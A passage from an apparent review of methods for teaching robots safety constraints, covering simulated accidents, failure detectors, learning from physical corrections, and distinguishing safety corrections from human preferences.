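*SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) does this with adversarial disturbances. It uses the failure set and a model of the dynamics to compute how close each state is to the backward reachable tube. While the expert performs the task, a computer adds a disturbance of random strength, up to a set maximum, to each command. The disturbance pushes the robot towards danger as directly as possible. The dataset records the expert's undisturbed command in each state, and a policy learns to copy these commands.

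The recordings are still safe examples, but they now include states close to the boundary and recoveries from them. In a simulation with a wheeled robot, tripling the maximum disturbance cut collisions from 19% to 7% and raised the task cost by about 6%. Adding random noise instead did not improve safety. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025), a successor, also reports fewer collisions with stronger disturbances, because the expert recovered from a wider range of risky states.

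The real-world test used a small quadcopter that a person flew with a game controller. The researchers trained on five demonstrations with two obstacle layouts, then flew each policy five times in each of four layouts. The policy from ordinary demonstrations crashed in 11 of 20 flights, while the SAFE-GIL policy did not crash. With a safety filter added, the ordinary policy still crashed in 40% of flights in one layout, because the filter used a model in which the quadcopter could tilt instantly.

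Twenty flights without a crash are good evidence that SAFE-GIL works for a small drone flying among pillars. However, SAFE-GIL needs a failure set specified in advance, so it can't learn from demonstrations that a robot should keep coffee away from laptops. It also makes demonstrations riskier. Ciftci and colleagues warn that an expert may fail to recover from a strong disturbance, and a robot arm that jerks a full mug towards a laptop could cause the spill that the training is meant to prevent. It would be better to start with an empty mug or a simulator.

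### Staging household accidents

A simulator can spill coffee thousands of times at no cost, but most robot simulators don't record that anything bad has happened. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, add a health score to every object and to the robot. It starts at 100 and falls with excessive force, heat, cold or liquid. For liquid, the damage at each moment is

$$d=\Lambda\,\max(n-n_0,\,0)$$

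where *n* is the number of simulated liquid particles touching the object, *n*₀ is the number it can tolerate, and Λ sets how fast damage builds up after that. A laptop gets a low *n*₀ and a high Λ, and a waterproof object the reverse.

The simulator comes with 32 household tasks, many of which have a shortcut that causes damage. GR00T, Nvidia's robot policy, opened a microwave door in 92% of runs but did so without damage in only 4%. A policy trained on unfiltered demonstrations wiped a countertop in every run, but safely in only 35%.

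Balaji and colleagues used the damage signal to show live health bars to the people giving demonstrations, to delete recordings in which any object's health fell below 95, and to subtract damage from the reward. Subtracting damage from the reward raised safe completion from 20% to 100% when a policy moved a cup of water. This treats damage as a penalty rather than a safety constraint, but the same labels could train a constraint.

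People still decide what counts as unsafe, because they set the thresholds and damage rates for each object by hand. If they set *n*₀ too high for a laptop, the simulator will label small spills on it as safe. Balaji and colleagues suggest that AI models could supply these values from common sense. That would save work, but the labels would contain the models' mistakes.

Written rules have a similar weakness. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, expresses its rules both as sentences and in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and when. One rule requires a jar to stay on the table until its lid is closed, because lifting an open jar would spill the contents. The rule is easy to check in simulation, but taken literally it also forbids lifting an empty open jar.

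The policy used to collect negatives also affects what they contain. In *MANIGUARD*, weak policies tended to break a rule as soon as they touched an object, while strong ones tended to do so in the middle of handling it. Accidents collected from a weak policy may therefore include few of the mistakes that a more capable robot will make.

The physics is also incomplete. Balaji and colleagues describe their damage models as approximations, and heat and liquid damage work in only one of the two simulators they support. The health score covers objects and the robot but not people, so it does not represent a scald or a startled person who knocks the mug while trying to catch it.

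### Changing one detail of a scene

If every simulated accident happens in a cluttered kitchen, a network may learn that clutter is dangerous. Researchers can guard against this with *contrast sets*, which are examples that differ in only one respect. For the mug task, two scenes might be identical except that the mug passes over a laptop in one and a chopping board in the other.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) uses contrast sets for a related problem, predicting during a run whether a robot policy will fail at its task. The method adds irrelevant objects to a scene or rewords the instruction, keeps the intended task the same, and runs the policy again. A small network then learns to estimate the risk of failure from the policy's internal activity, and a separate set of runs determines the risk level that triggers an alarm.

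The table compares this with SAFE, the same detector without contrast sets. The first two columns of numbers show how well the risk scores separate failed from successful runs across the alarm levels tested. The last two show F1, which combines the share of failures a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA are robot policies.

| Setting | Separation, SAFE | Separation, SAFECAST | F1, SAFECAST | F1, always predicting failure |
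|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, π0 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Simulated, OpenVLA | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Real arm, π0 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Real arm, π0-FAST | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Contrast sets improved separation in every setting, but for π0 on the real arm, a detector that always predicted failure would have had a better F1 score because that policy failed so often. Rajaprakash and colleagues also found that a detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs beat one trained only on real runs, which is encouraging for simulated negatives. However, task failure differs from unsafe behaviour. A robot can drop a sponge without causing harm, or carry coffee over a laptop and still deliver it successfully.

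Edited scenes are more relevant to safety constraints when the changed detail is itself dangerous. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes tests that used a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what a robot will observe after each action. The researchers edited hazards into images of a tabletop and had the model generate video of what the robot would do. They chose cases where the instruction and starting image alone were not enough to judge safety. When they rebuilt the scenes with real props, the robot showed the predicted unsafe behaviour. This supports using generated video to find hazards, although the model may still miss some.

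### Accidents imagined in words and pictures

A language model can also generate imaginary accidents to use as negative examples. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a benchmark built around hazardous scenes, describes a method called Safety-as-Policy that does this. A model that handles text and images makes up a risky scene and an instruction, and an image generator draws the scene. The first model then writes robot code for the task, predicts what harm the code would do, and revises a written set of safety lessons. It repeats this ten times, with a different scene each time.

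The designers tested Safety-as-Policy on 100 generated scenes, with 20 runs of each, and on ten real tasks. It was safer than robot planners without these lessons and completed more tasks. When an instruction told it to pour liquid onto a table with a computer on it, it moved the computer first. Its performance fell, especially on electrical hazards and hazards to people, when the designers replaced the changing scenes with a fixed set.

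The same AI model, GPT-4o, predicted the consequences during training and graded the results in the automated evaluation, so the evaluation can miss the same dangers that training missed. If GPT-4o has not learned that a certain cleaning fluid gives off toxic fumes, it won't predict the accident or mark the robot down for causing it. Human volunteers also graded some results, which is a partial check. Another weakness is that the lessons advise a planner but don't define which states are safe, so a safety filter could not use them to decide when an arm must start braking.

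### Evidence from real robots

Few studies test whether manufactured negative examples make a real robot safer. *DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses an optimality argument similar to the one behind CF-KKT. The researchers simulate random commands and label a run unsafe if it costs less than a safe demonstration. Using the learned costs and constraints, a real arm stacked cubes and built a pyramid. In simulation, collisions caused 0% to 10% of runs to fail, depending on the task. The researchers didn't test the constraints separately, so it is unclear how many collisions the negative examples prevented.

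*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard that checks the predicted outcome of a robot's next few movements before the robot makes them. The guard learned from about 25,000 labelled stretches of hazard data from two simulation suites and a real robot. On the training tasks, it cut the share of hazardous trials from 27.0% to 10.8% without reducing task success. Because the training data included real hazards, this result doesn't show how well a guard trained only on simulated hazards would work.

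Balaji and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. They trained two sets of policies entirely in simulation, one on ordinary demonstrations and one on recordings with the damaging runs removed, and moved both to a real arm. The tasks were shelving a cereal box next to fragile objects and pouring water near a laptop. Over 20 trials each, unsafe behaviour fell from 75% to 15% of trials, and task completion was similar at 70% and 75%.

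That is a large effect, but the filter wasn't the only difference between the two sets. The filtered recordings also included demonstrations by people who could see the live health bars, so better demonstrators may account for part of the gain. The policies also received each object's position directly instead of finding it with a camera, so there was no risk of failing to detect the laptop.

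## How a physical correction becomes a change in the robot's rules

A person standing next to a robot can often see an accident coming and push the arm away in time. The push is evidence of a hazard, obtained before anything breaks, but most robots make no use of it. Under *impedance control*, the standard way for an arm to respond to touch, the arm behaves like a spring, yielding while someone pushes and returning to its planned path when they let go. If that path carries a mug over a laptop, the person has to keep pushing until the mug is past the laptop, and do the same on the next trip.

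In 2017, Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey, Marcia O'Malley and Anca Dragan published a method that treats a person's push on the robot as information about what that person wants. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes the method in full, along with a 2018 refinement.

### One push, step by step

The robot scores each possible path by its features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and follows the path with the highest total. Suppose its features include distance from the laptop and how upright the mug is. The weight on distance starts at zero, so the robot heads straight over the keyboard, and someone pushes the arm sideways. The robot then does the following:

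1. It registers the push as extra torque at its joints, and the arm gives way.
2. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, to estimate the path that the person wanted.
3. It totals each feature along the old path and the bent one, and takes the difference.
4. It changes the weights in proportion to these differences.
5. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows that.

The second step uses the formula

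$$\xi_h=\xi_r+\mu A^{-1}U$$

where ξ with subscript *r* is the robot's path and ξ with subscript *h* is the person's intended one. *U* contains the push at the moment it happened and zeros at all other times, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix *A* ties each point on the path to its neighbours, so a push at one instant bends the path smoothly and leaves both ends in place. On a path of five points, for example, a push that moves the middle point by 12 centimetres moves the points on either side of it by 6.

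The update rule in the fourth step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big]$$

where θ is the list of weights, Φ gives the feature totals along a path and α sets the size of the change. If the push raises the total for distance from 0.2 to 0.5 and α is 2, the weight on distance goes from 0 to 0.6. The rule comes from assuming that the bent path is better than the old one by the person's own standards. The robot looks for weights that separate the two scores as much as possible, minus a charge for moving far from its starting weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the formula above.

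This method learns a penalty rather than a hard constraint, so a large enough saving in time could still outweigh it. But the robot keeps what it learned after the person stops pushing. In a simulation with a laptop in the way, the robot avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections, whereas a robot that only adjusted its path needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

Losey and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. The arm started each task with a wrong objective that made it tilt the cup, carry it too high or take it over a laptop. Compared with impedance control, learning significantly reduced the force people used, the time they spent pushing and the error in the robot's path. On a seven-point scale, people rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1 with learning and 1.7 without, but they didn't find the learning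 robot any more predictable. The researchers had chosen the right behaviour themselves and shown it to the participants beforehand, so the study tested whether people can convey a known rule by pushing. It didn't address how to tell whether a person is pushing for safety or out of personal preference.

### Changing one feature at a time

It is hard to push a jointed arm sideways without also twisting it. Suppose the push in the example tips the mug slightly, and the total for uprightness falls from 1.0 to 0.9. The update rule then lowers the weight on uprightness by 0.2. The person wanted to protect the laptop, but the robot will now also accept more tilt.

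The 2018 version assumes that a person means to change only one feature at any moment. It finds the feature that changed most, here the distance from the laptop, and updates only that feature's weight. The person can still correct another feature a moment later. In a simulation where the person tended to pull the cup towards their own body by accident, they had to correct the original version during an average of 5.24 time steps and the 2018 version during 3.56.

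Twelve people then compared the two versions on the real arm. In one task only the height above the table was wrong, and in the other the angle of the cup was wrong too. When both features needed correcting, the one-at-a-time version ended with more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, that version protected the cup's angle better but learned the height significantly less well. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt they had less to undo. But they pushed for about as long and as hard with either version, and neither version led the robot to follow clearly better paths overall.

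The advantage probably grows with the number of features, since a push can disturb more of them, but these experiments used only two or three. They also gave the robot every feature it needed.

### Cutting away possible constraints

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use corrections to learn a safety constraint directly. Their robot runs on model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. A path ξ is safe if a weighted sum of features, *g*, is at most zero. The planner minimises

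$$B(\xi,\theta)=J(\xi)-\gamma\ln\!\big(-g_\theta(\xi)\big)$$

where *J* is the task cost and γ sets how cautious the robot is. The second term grows without limit as the path nears the boundary, so no gain in the task can carry the robot across it.

The method uses only the direction of a push and ignores its size. It makes two assumptions. On average, a push points in a direction that would lower *B* if the planner knew the person's own constraint. And people intervene while the robot is still safe, since correcting a car after it has crashed is useless. For a push in direction *a*, the true weights must therefore satisfy

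$$\langle a,\nabla B(\xi,\theta)\rangle\le 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_\theta(\xi)<0$$

Both conditions turn out to be linear in the weights, so each one makes a straight cut through the space of possible constraints.

Suppose coffee spills when tilt and speed together get too high, and the robot is looking for a rule of the form

$$\theta_1 T+\theta_2 v\le 10$$

with the tilt *T* in degrees and the speed *v* in centimetres per second. At first it knows only that both weights lie between 0 and 1. The possible constraints form a square of area 1, and the robot starts with a guess at its centre, where both weights are 0.5.

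The robot carries the mug upright at 12.5 centimetres per second, and a person pushes back on the arm to slow it down. With θ₂ at 0.5, the planner had chosen that as the best balance between speed and safety. The person wants to go slower, so θ₂ must be at least 0.5. The coffee hasn't spilled yet, so 12.5 × θ₂ must be below 10, which puts θ₂ below 0.8. These two bounds reduce the square of possible values to a strip of area 0.3, and the next guess is the centre of that strip.

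Later the robot holds the mug still at a tilt of 12.5 degrees, and someone levels it. By the same reasoning, θ₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The remaining area is 0.09, so the two pushes have eliminated 91% of the possible constraints. If the mug is tilted and moving at the same time, the cuts are slanted, but the method is the same.

### The limit on corrections and the failure test

For each new guess, the robot takes the centre of the largest ellipse that fits in the remaining region, or the equivalent shape if there are more than two weights. Xie and colleagues prove that with *r* weights, each correction then removes at least 1/*r* of the region's volume. The number of corrections therefore has an upper limit:

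$$K=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\!\big(\tau_r\,\rho^{r}/\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_0)\big)}{\ln(1-1/r)}\right\rceil$$

Here Vol(Θ₀) is the volume of the starting region, τ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *r* dimensions, and ρ is the radius of a ball of weights that the person would accept. No valid cut can remove any of that ball. After *K* cuts the region would be smaller than the ball, so the robot must have found an acceptable guess before then.

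The test used a simulated pendulum with two unknown weights, each between −6 and 2, and a tolerance of 0.02. For these values, the formula gives 15.6, which rounds up to 16 corrections. The paper reports 17.28, apparently because the calculation left out the factor π in the area of a disc. In 50 runs with simulated corrections, the method needed an average of 11.8 corrections. A method that also used the size of each correction needed 240.

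The limit rises quickly with the number of weights. Ten weights with the same range and tolerance would raise it to 560. That is far more than anyone would tolerate in a kitchen, although typical numbers may be much lower.

The starting region may also exclude the true constraint, in which case the remaining region shrinks towards the starting region's edge. If the guess is very close to that edge when the corrections run out, the algorithm reports that the true constraint is probably outside the starting region. When the researchers gave the pendulum a range that excluded one of the true weights, the algorithm stopped after seven corrections with its guess moving towards the edge. Several mistaken pushes could presumably move the guess there too, so an engineer who sees this warning can't be sure whether the range was wrong or the person made mistakes.

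### The water-pouring arm

Fifteen people taught a real robot arm to carry a watering pot past a sink and pour water into the sink on the way. The robot did not have the sink's exact position or size. The researchers sealed the nozzle during the lessons and opened it once the person was satisfied. Each person taught the task five times, making up to 15 corrections each time.

The arm succeeded in 84% of trials, and successful lessons took only 6.9 corrections on average. A trial counted as a success if more than 50 grams of water landed in the sink. This criterion measures pouring better than safety, because an arm that also splashed the counter could pass.

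The same people used a keyboard to teach a simulated drone to fly through a gate, and succeeded in 89% of trials. The learned boundary matched only the gate's top edge. All the targets were above the gate, so the drone kept drifting upwards and people mostly corrected it there. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if given a target below the gate. Like demonstrations, corrections reveal a constraint only where the task brings the robot close to it.

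### Comparing a correction with its neighbours

Both methods so far need a list of features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) trains a neural network to score the robot's states directly, so nobody has to supply the features. It also combines corrections with full demonstrations and rankings of the robot's own attempts.

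For a correction, the computer makes smooth random changes to the corrected stretch of motion. The network then learns to score the person's version above these alternatives, and above the stretch that the person replaced. If *R* is the total score of a stretch, the modelled probability that the correction ξ_c is better than an alternative ξ′ is

$$P(\xi_c\succ\xi')=\frac{e^{R(\xi_c)}}{e^{R(\xi_c)}+e^{R(\xi')}}$$

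If the network scores the corrected motion 2 and an alternative 1, it predicts a 0.73 probability that the person prefers the correction, and training pushes that probability towards 1. Training uses demonstrations in the same way, but compares motions over the whole task. When the person ranks motions, the ranking provides the comparisons directly. The robot trains three such networks, and where they disagree, it can show the person two motions and ask which is better.

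In simulations of Mehta and Losey's method with six inputs per task, two of each of the three kinds of input worked better than six of one kind or three each of two kinds. In a study where fifteen people taught three tasks between them, the method outperformed all three comparison methods at keeping a robot away from the user, and two of the three on the other tasks. When the robot already had every relevant feature, the method did no better than older ones and sometimes did worse, but it did better than them on the laptop task when the robot had no feature for the laptop.

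Comparing the corrected path with its neighbours can penalise paths that are just as safe. If someone moves the mug to 20 centimetres from the laptop, a path at 25 centimetres counts as worse, although it is at least as safe. The method learns what the person likes best, but a safety constraint has to separate acceptable paths from unacceptable ones.

### What the moment of a correction reveals

People also choose when to intervene. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that this timing helps a robot guess, early in a push, where the person wants it to go. It did little to help the robot estimate the task's constraints precisely.

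Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested two ideas about what the timing of a push means. Either the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse to the person until they step in, or it looks better up to a peak and then gets worse. Under each idea, the motion before the push gives a series of comparisons, such as "this moment was better than the next one". The motion after the push gives further comparisons between what the person did and what the robot had planned, either point by point or for the whole path. A neural network learns a value for each moment from these comparisons.

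The data were 876 corrections that 120 people made while an arm picked up and placed objects. The table shows how well each kind of comparison predicted the person's intended goal, where zero is a perfect match, and the time left until the correction:

| Comparisons used in training | Error in the goal | Error in the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push, steadily worse | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before the push, better then worse | 0.24 | 1.11 s |
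| After the push, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| After the push, whole path | 0.70 | 1.12 s |

The motion after the push was best for finding the goal, and the steady decline before the push was best for predicting when it would happen. A model that combined the two did about as well on each test as the better of the two alone. It also worked nearly as well on people whose corrections were not in the training data.

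A robot that could predict a correction one second ahead might slow down before anyone had to touch it. But the forecasts assumed the robot knew the true goal, and they used only runs that somebody corrected, so they show when a push will come only if there is going to be one. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot, and placing an object in the wrong spot is much less serious than scalding someone.

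### What distorts a correction

A late reaction does the most harm to methods that assume the robot is still safe when the person corrects it. In the coffee example, suppose the true θ₂ is 0.7, so an upright mug spills above 14.3 centimetres per second. If the person reacts only when the mug is moving at 16, the robot concludes that 16 was safe and that θ₂ is below 0.625. This cut rules out the true value, and no later correction can restore it. Xie and colleagues name wrong corrections as the main reason for failures in their user studies, and suggest loosening each cut slightly or screening out suspicious corrections.

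Overshoot is worse for the 2017 update rule. If a startled person shoves the mug twice as far as necessary, the difference in features may double, and the change in the weight with it. A person too weak to move a stiff arm far bends the path only a little, so the weight changes too little. Using only the direction of the correction avoids both errors, as long as the robot can detect the push. In the water-pouring study, any touch made the arm go slack, so strength hardly mattered, but some people were wary of the robot and still corrected it timidly. Losey and colleagues deliberately kept some resistance, because it lets people feel where the robot is heading and whether it needs more correction.

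How often a robot fails also affects how people correct it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 60 people each watched an arm place 64 objects. The arm was set to fail 75% of the time for half of them and 25% of the time for the rest. People failed to correct 11.3% of the less reliable arm's mistakes and 2.8% of the more reliable one's. They also tended to step in later with the less reliable arm, and gave the more reliable one more unnecessary corrections (9.8% against 2.0%). The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt.

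This makes it risky to treat an uncorrected run as a safe example. With the error rates above, about 26% of the bad robot's uncorrected runs would have been failures, compared with about 1% of the good robot's. Wang and colleagues give these shares as 4.1% and 7.1% and advise trusting a lack of correction less when the robot is good, but their rates of missed and unnecessary corrections imply that it should be trusted less when the robot is bad. A household robot is likely to perform worst when it is new, which is also when it most needs to learn from its owner.

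These people had agreed to watch the robot and had nothing else to do. Someone cooking dinner would miss more hazards, and even a careful observer would miss some. If a lamp cord has caught on a glass pitcher hidden behind the robot's arm, nobody pushes the arm away, and the robot gets no correction until the pitcher is falling.

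## Telling a safety correction from a preference

Someone who pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop may be protecting the laptop from coffee, or may just dislike having a mug carried across their work. Losey and colleagues assume that people often push on purpose, because they believe the robot is doing something incorrect. This assumption covers both cases, but the robot has to store them differently.

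If a robot stores a safety correction as a preference, it may carry coffee over a keyboard when people are in a hurry. The opposite mistake stops the robot from doing useful work. For example, if someone pushes its arm aside because it is blocking the television, and the robot stores this as a safety constraint, it may later fail to deliver medicine because the route crosses the living room.

### How much one push proves

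The robot can treat each push as a choice between routes. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the maximum-entropy model of noisy choice to pushes as well as demonstrations.

Suppose the short route over the laptop costs 4 points and the detour costs 6, and a person pushes the arm onto the detour. They may have a hard rule against crossing the laptop, in which case they always choose the detour. Or they may attach a penalty of 4 to crossing it, so that the short route costs them 8 in total. With β at 1, the probability that a person with this penalty chooses the detour is

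$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6}+e^{-(4+4)}}\approx 0.88$$

One push therefore favours the hard rule by only 1/0.88, or 1.14 to 1, and three pushes favour it by 1.46 to 1. If the two explanations start out equally likely, three pushes raise the probability of the hard rule from 50% to 59%.

Now suppose a chair blocks the usual way round and the detour costs 14. Someone with a penalty of 4 would nearly always accept the short route, so a push onto the detour is strong evidence of a hard rule:

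| Cost of the detour | Chance of choosing it with a penalty of 4 | Odds for the hard rule after one push |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 88% | 1.14 to 1 |
| 8 | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 12% | 8 to 1 |
| 14 | 0.25% | about 400 to 1 |

One push onto the 14-point detour provides as much evidence as 47 pushes onto the 6-point detour, so a push helps distinguish a safety correction from a preference mainly when the detour loses many points.

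As with demonstrations, larger penalties remain possible. Someone with a penalty of 12 would still choose the 14-point detour 88% of the time.

The 400 to 1 ratio also depends on people choosing carefully, and it falls to 2.8 to 1 if β is 0.1. People also sometimes push needlessly. At the rates of needless and missed corrections that Wang and colleagues measured for the more reliable arm, one push onto the costly detour would favour the hard rule by only about 10 to 1.

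### Force, timing, repetition and exceptions

Long detours are rare, so it would help if the push showed whether the person was worried. A frightened person may push harder than one who is only expressing a preference. The review *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) reports that force sensors capture patterns of pushing and pulling quickly and accurately, but that a person's intent is hard to separate from disturbances in the environment. *Robots Taking Initiative in Collaborative Object Manipulation* (2023), a study of people moving objects together, calls communication through force "not well understood". Measurements of force and motion did help predict what people intended to do with the shared object, but this is very different from detecting fear.

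The force of a correction can also be a misleading sign of whether it is about safety. People push a stiff arm harder whatever their reason, so a hard push may only express a preference. And someone who sees a robot moving a full mug of coffee toward a toddler may guide the arm away very gently, because a shove would spill the coffee.

The timing of a push has similar problems. Wang and Fitzgerald point out that the decision to step in is subjective and doesn't always match whether the robot is failing. One of their models draws on research suggesting that people watch continuously and intervene once deviations have added up. If so, a series of small annoyances could end in a push as sudden as one caused by a hazard. Their method uses timing to infer what people prefer and doesn't try to detect danger.

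Corrections repeated across tasks help show what a person cares about, as repeated demonstrations do, but people also repeat corrections that reflect only their tastes. Someone who hates rings on a wooden table will move the mug every day. Unless the detour takes a lot of extra time or effort in at least one task, repetition adds little evidence that the person is following a rule rather than weighing a penalty.

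An accepted exception is more informative. Suppose the detour costs 14, and the robot carries coffee over the laptop while the owner watches without intervening. An owner with a hard rule would allow this only by mistake. If people miss errors at the rates found in the study by Wang and colleagues, the lack of a push favours a penalty over a hard rule by between 9 and 36 to 1. However, the exception may have had a reason that the robot didn't record, such as an empty mug or a broken laptop. The robot also has to take the risk before it gets the evidence, so this is a poor signal to seek out.

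### Pushes that no known feature explains

The example so far assumes that the robot has a feature for the laptop. But the person may be protecting something for which the robot has no feature, in which case both explanations are wrong.

Bobu and colleagues try to detect this by estimating β instead of fixing it. If the person seems to be choosing well by some combination of known features, β comes out high. If their behaviour looks random whatever weights the robot tries, β comes out low, and the robot is probably missing a feature. For a push *u*, the estimate is

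$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\big)}$$

where *u*\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, *k* is the number of directions in which a person can push, and λ sets how much people mind the effort.

For example, suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table. Someone pushes down with 10 units of force and sideways with 1, so the squared force is 101. A push straight down would have needed only 100, a difference of 1. If they push sideways with 10 units as well, the difference is 100 and β is 100 times lower. Pushing sideways doesn't change the height, so they probably cared about something else too. The robot then changes its weights in proportion to the probability that its features explain the push.

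In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, this method matched the standard update when the correction concerned a feature in the robot's model. When the feature was missing from the model, this method brought the robot significantly closer to the desired behaviour than the standard update did, and people reported less unwanted learning.

The method can assign high confidence to a wrong explanation when features are correlated. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to move a cup while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from the person. From one starting position, it correctly had low confidence in every explanation. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot assigned high confidence to avoiding the laptop as the explanation. A robot that made this mistake at home would keep hot coffee away from a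 laptop, but would carry it close to the person in a room with no laptop.

Low confidence doesn't show that a push was about safety, either. It can result as easily from a missing feature for a preference as from a missing feature for a hazard. The method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a person whose behavior doesn't fit the noisy-choice model.

### What people say

Speech can name the thing that matters. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, built a system for wheeled robots that works as follows:

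1. A person gives a command, such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape".
2. A vision-language model, which matches words to images, draws a box around that area in the camera picture.
3. The system uses depth measurements to project the box onto the floor, and adds it to the failure set.
4. It recomputes the backward reachable tube, starting from the previous one to save time.
5. A safety filter takes over whenever the robot's planner would enter the tube.

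The system stores every such command as a hard limit. In one simulated home, the person didn't want the robot to dirty an expensive rug. In another, they wanted it to avoid an exercise area. Santos and colleagues say someone may be working out there, or the owner may want the mat to stay clean. The first reason is about injury and the second is about housekeeping, but the command and the resulting constraint are the same. The update only adds to the failure set, so the owner can't use it to withdraw the rule after the workout.

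The tests do show that the way a robot stores a command affects whether it obeys. A comparison version had no safety filter and instead gave its planner a high penalty for entering the forbidden area. In the rug test, that robot slowed down, failed to find another way and drove over the rug. In the exercise test, it collided. The version with the filter obeyed the command in both tests. A real robot with the filter also kept out of a taped-off area, but took 26.2 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 17.6 for a robot that ignored the tape. The extra time is reasonable if the area is dangerous, but hard to justify if someone only wants to keep a mat clean.

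Vague wording made the rule too broad. When the person said "floormat and weights", the forbidden area was 0.83 times its true size, but with "exercise station" it was 4.04 times its true size and covered most of the room. Late warnings also limited what the robot could avoid. Recomputing the tube took about 3 seconds in one test, and when the command came 12 seconds into the run, the robot could no longer avoid the area completely.

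Tone is another possible clue. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a system that converts remarks into multipliers on the robot's current speed and force. "Way too rough" produces a larger change than "just a bit", and a request to stop has its own flag. The system therefore distinguishes emergencies from adjustments, but it doesn't distinguish safety corrections from preferences. "Way too rough" lowers the force without setting a maximum, even though the person may have been in pain. The system also ignores remarks that contain no clear instruction, such as "I'm sore", which could be important safety information when the robot is touching the speaker.

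*In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) separates physical constraints from preferences by the source of the feedback. Its robot tidies tables using plans from a language model. Simulator reports that an action is impossible or causes a collision or collapse count as physical constraints, while a person's instructions and rearrangements count as preferences. The robot learned preferences well in tests, but the designers' scheme assigns these labels without regard to the content of the feedback, so an owner who takes a glass off a wobbly stack is treated as expressing a preference. The source is also a less clear guide outside the simulator, where human observers supply both kinds of feedback as speech or text.

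### Asking directly

The robot could also ask the person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a very similar problem. A person whose demonstrations pass the laptop at widely varying distances may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, this improved the learned reward, while asking without naming the feature made it slightly worse. But the researchers had told everyone that all the features mattered, so the study could not show whether asking reveals that someone doesn't care about a feature.

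Choosing between two routes takes less physical effort than demonstrating one. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) showed 12 people pairs of simulated routes for a robot carrying coffee near a laptop and a person. Telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about made the questions easier to answer and improved the weights it learned.

That instruction, though, removes the information the robot needs to tell a rule from a penalty. If people attend only to the distance from the laptop, their answers show that further is better, but not how much time or spilled coffee they would accept to get it. Merker and colleagues found in simulation that answers guided this way carried no information about how to weigh the uncertain feature against the others. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature. The method also limits the size of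 the weights, so it cannot represent a rule that nothing can outweigh.

A better question is whether a route is acceptable. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) combines questions about whether a single run satisfies the rule with questions about which of two runs is better. This often reduces the number of yes-or-no labels needed. For the mug, the most useful yes-or-no question is about a long detour, such as "If going round took 14 seconds, could I carry coffee over the laptop?" Someone with a penalty of 4 should say yes, and someone with a hard rule should say no. An honest answer is as informative as a push in the same situation, and it doesn't put the laptop at risk. However, people may answer carelessly and say "never" about something they would allow.

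### What to do while in doubt

No study appears to have tested directly whether a robot can tell a safety correction from a preference. In most systems, the designers decide in advance how to treat corrections. Santos and colleagues treat every command as a hard limit, while Mehta and Losey learn a reward from every correction and leave safety limits to the designer. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work on learning constraints for needing either a known task reward or separate labels for task and safety, when real preferences mix the two. A direct test would have to assign people reasons for correcting a robot, some about danger and some about taste, and measure how often the robot correctly identified which kind of reason was behind a correction.

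Until then, a robot needs a way to handle ambiguous pushes. It could treat each one as a safety rule until told otherwise, ask the person what the push meant, or consider both explanations and choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

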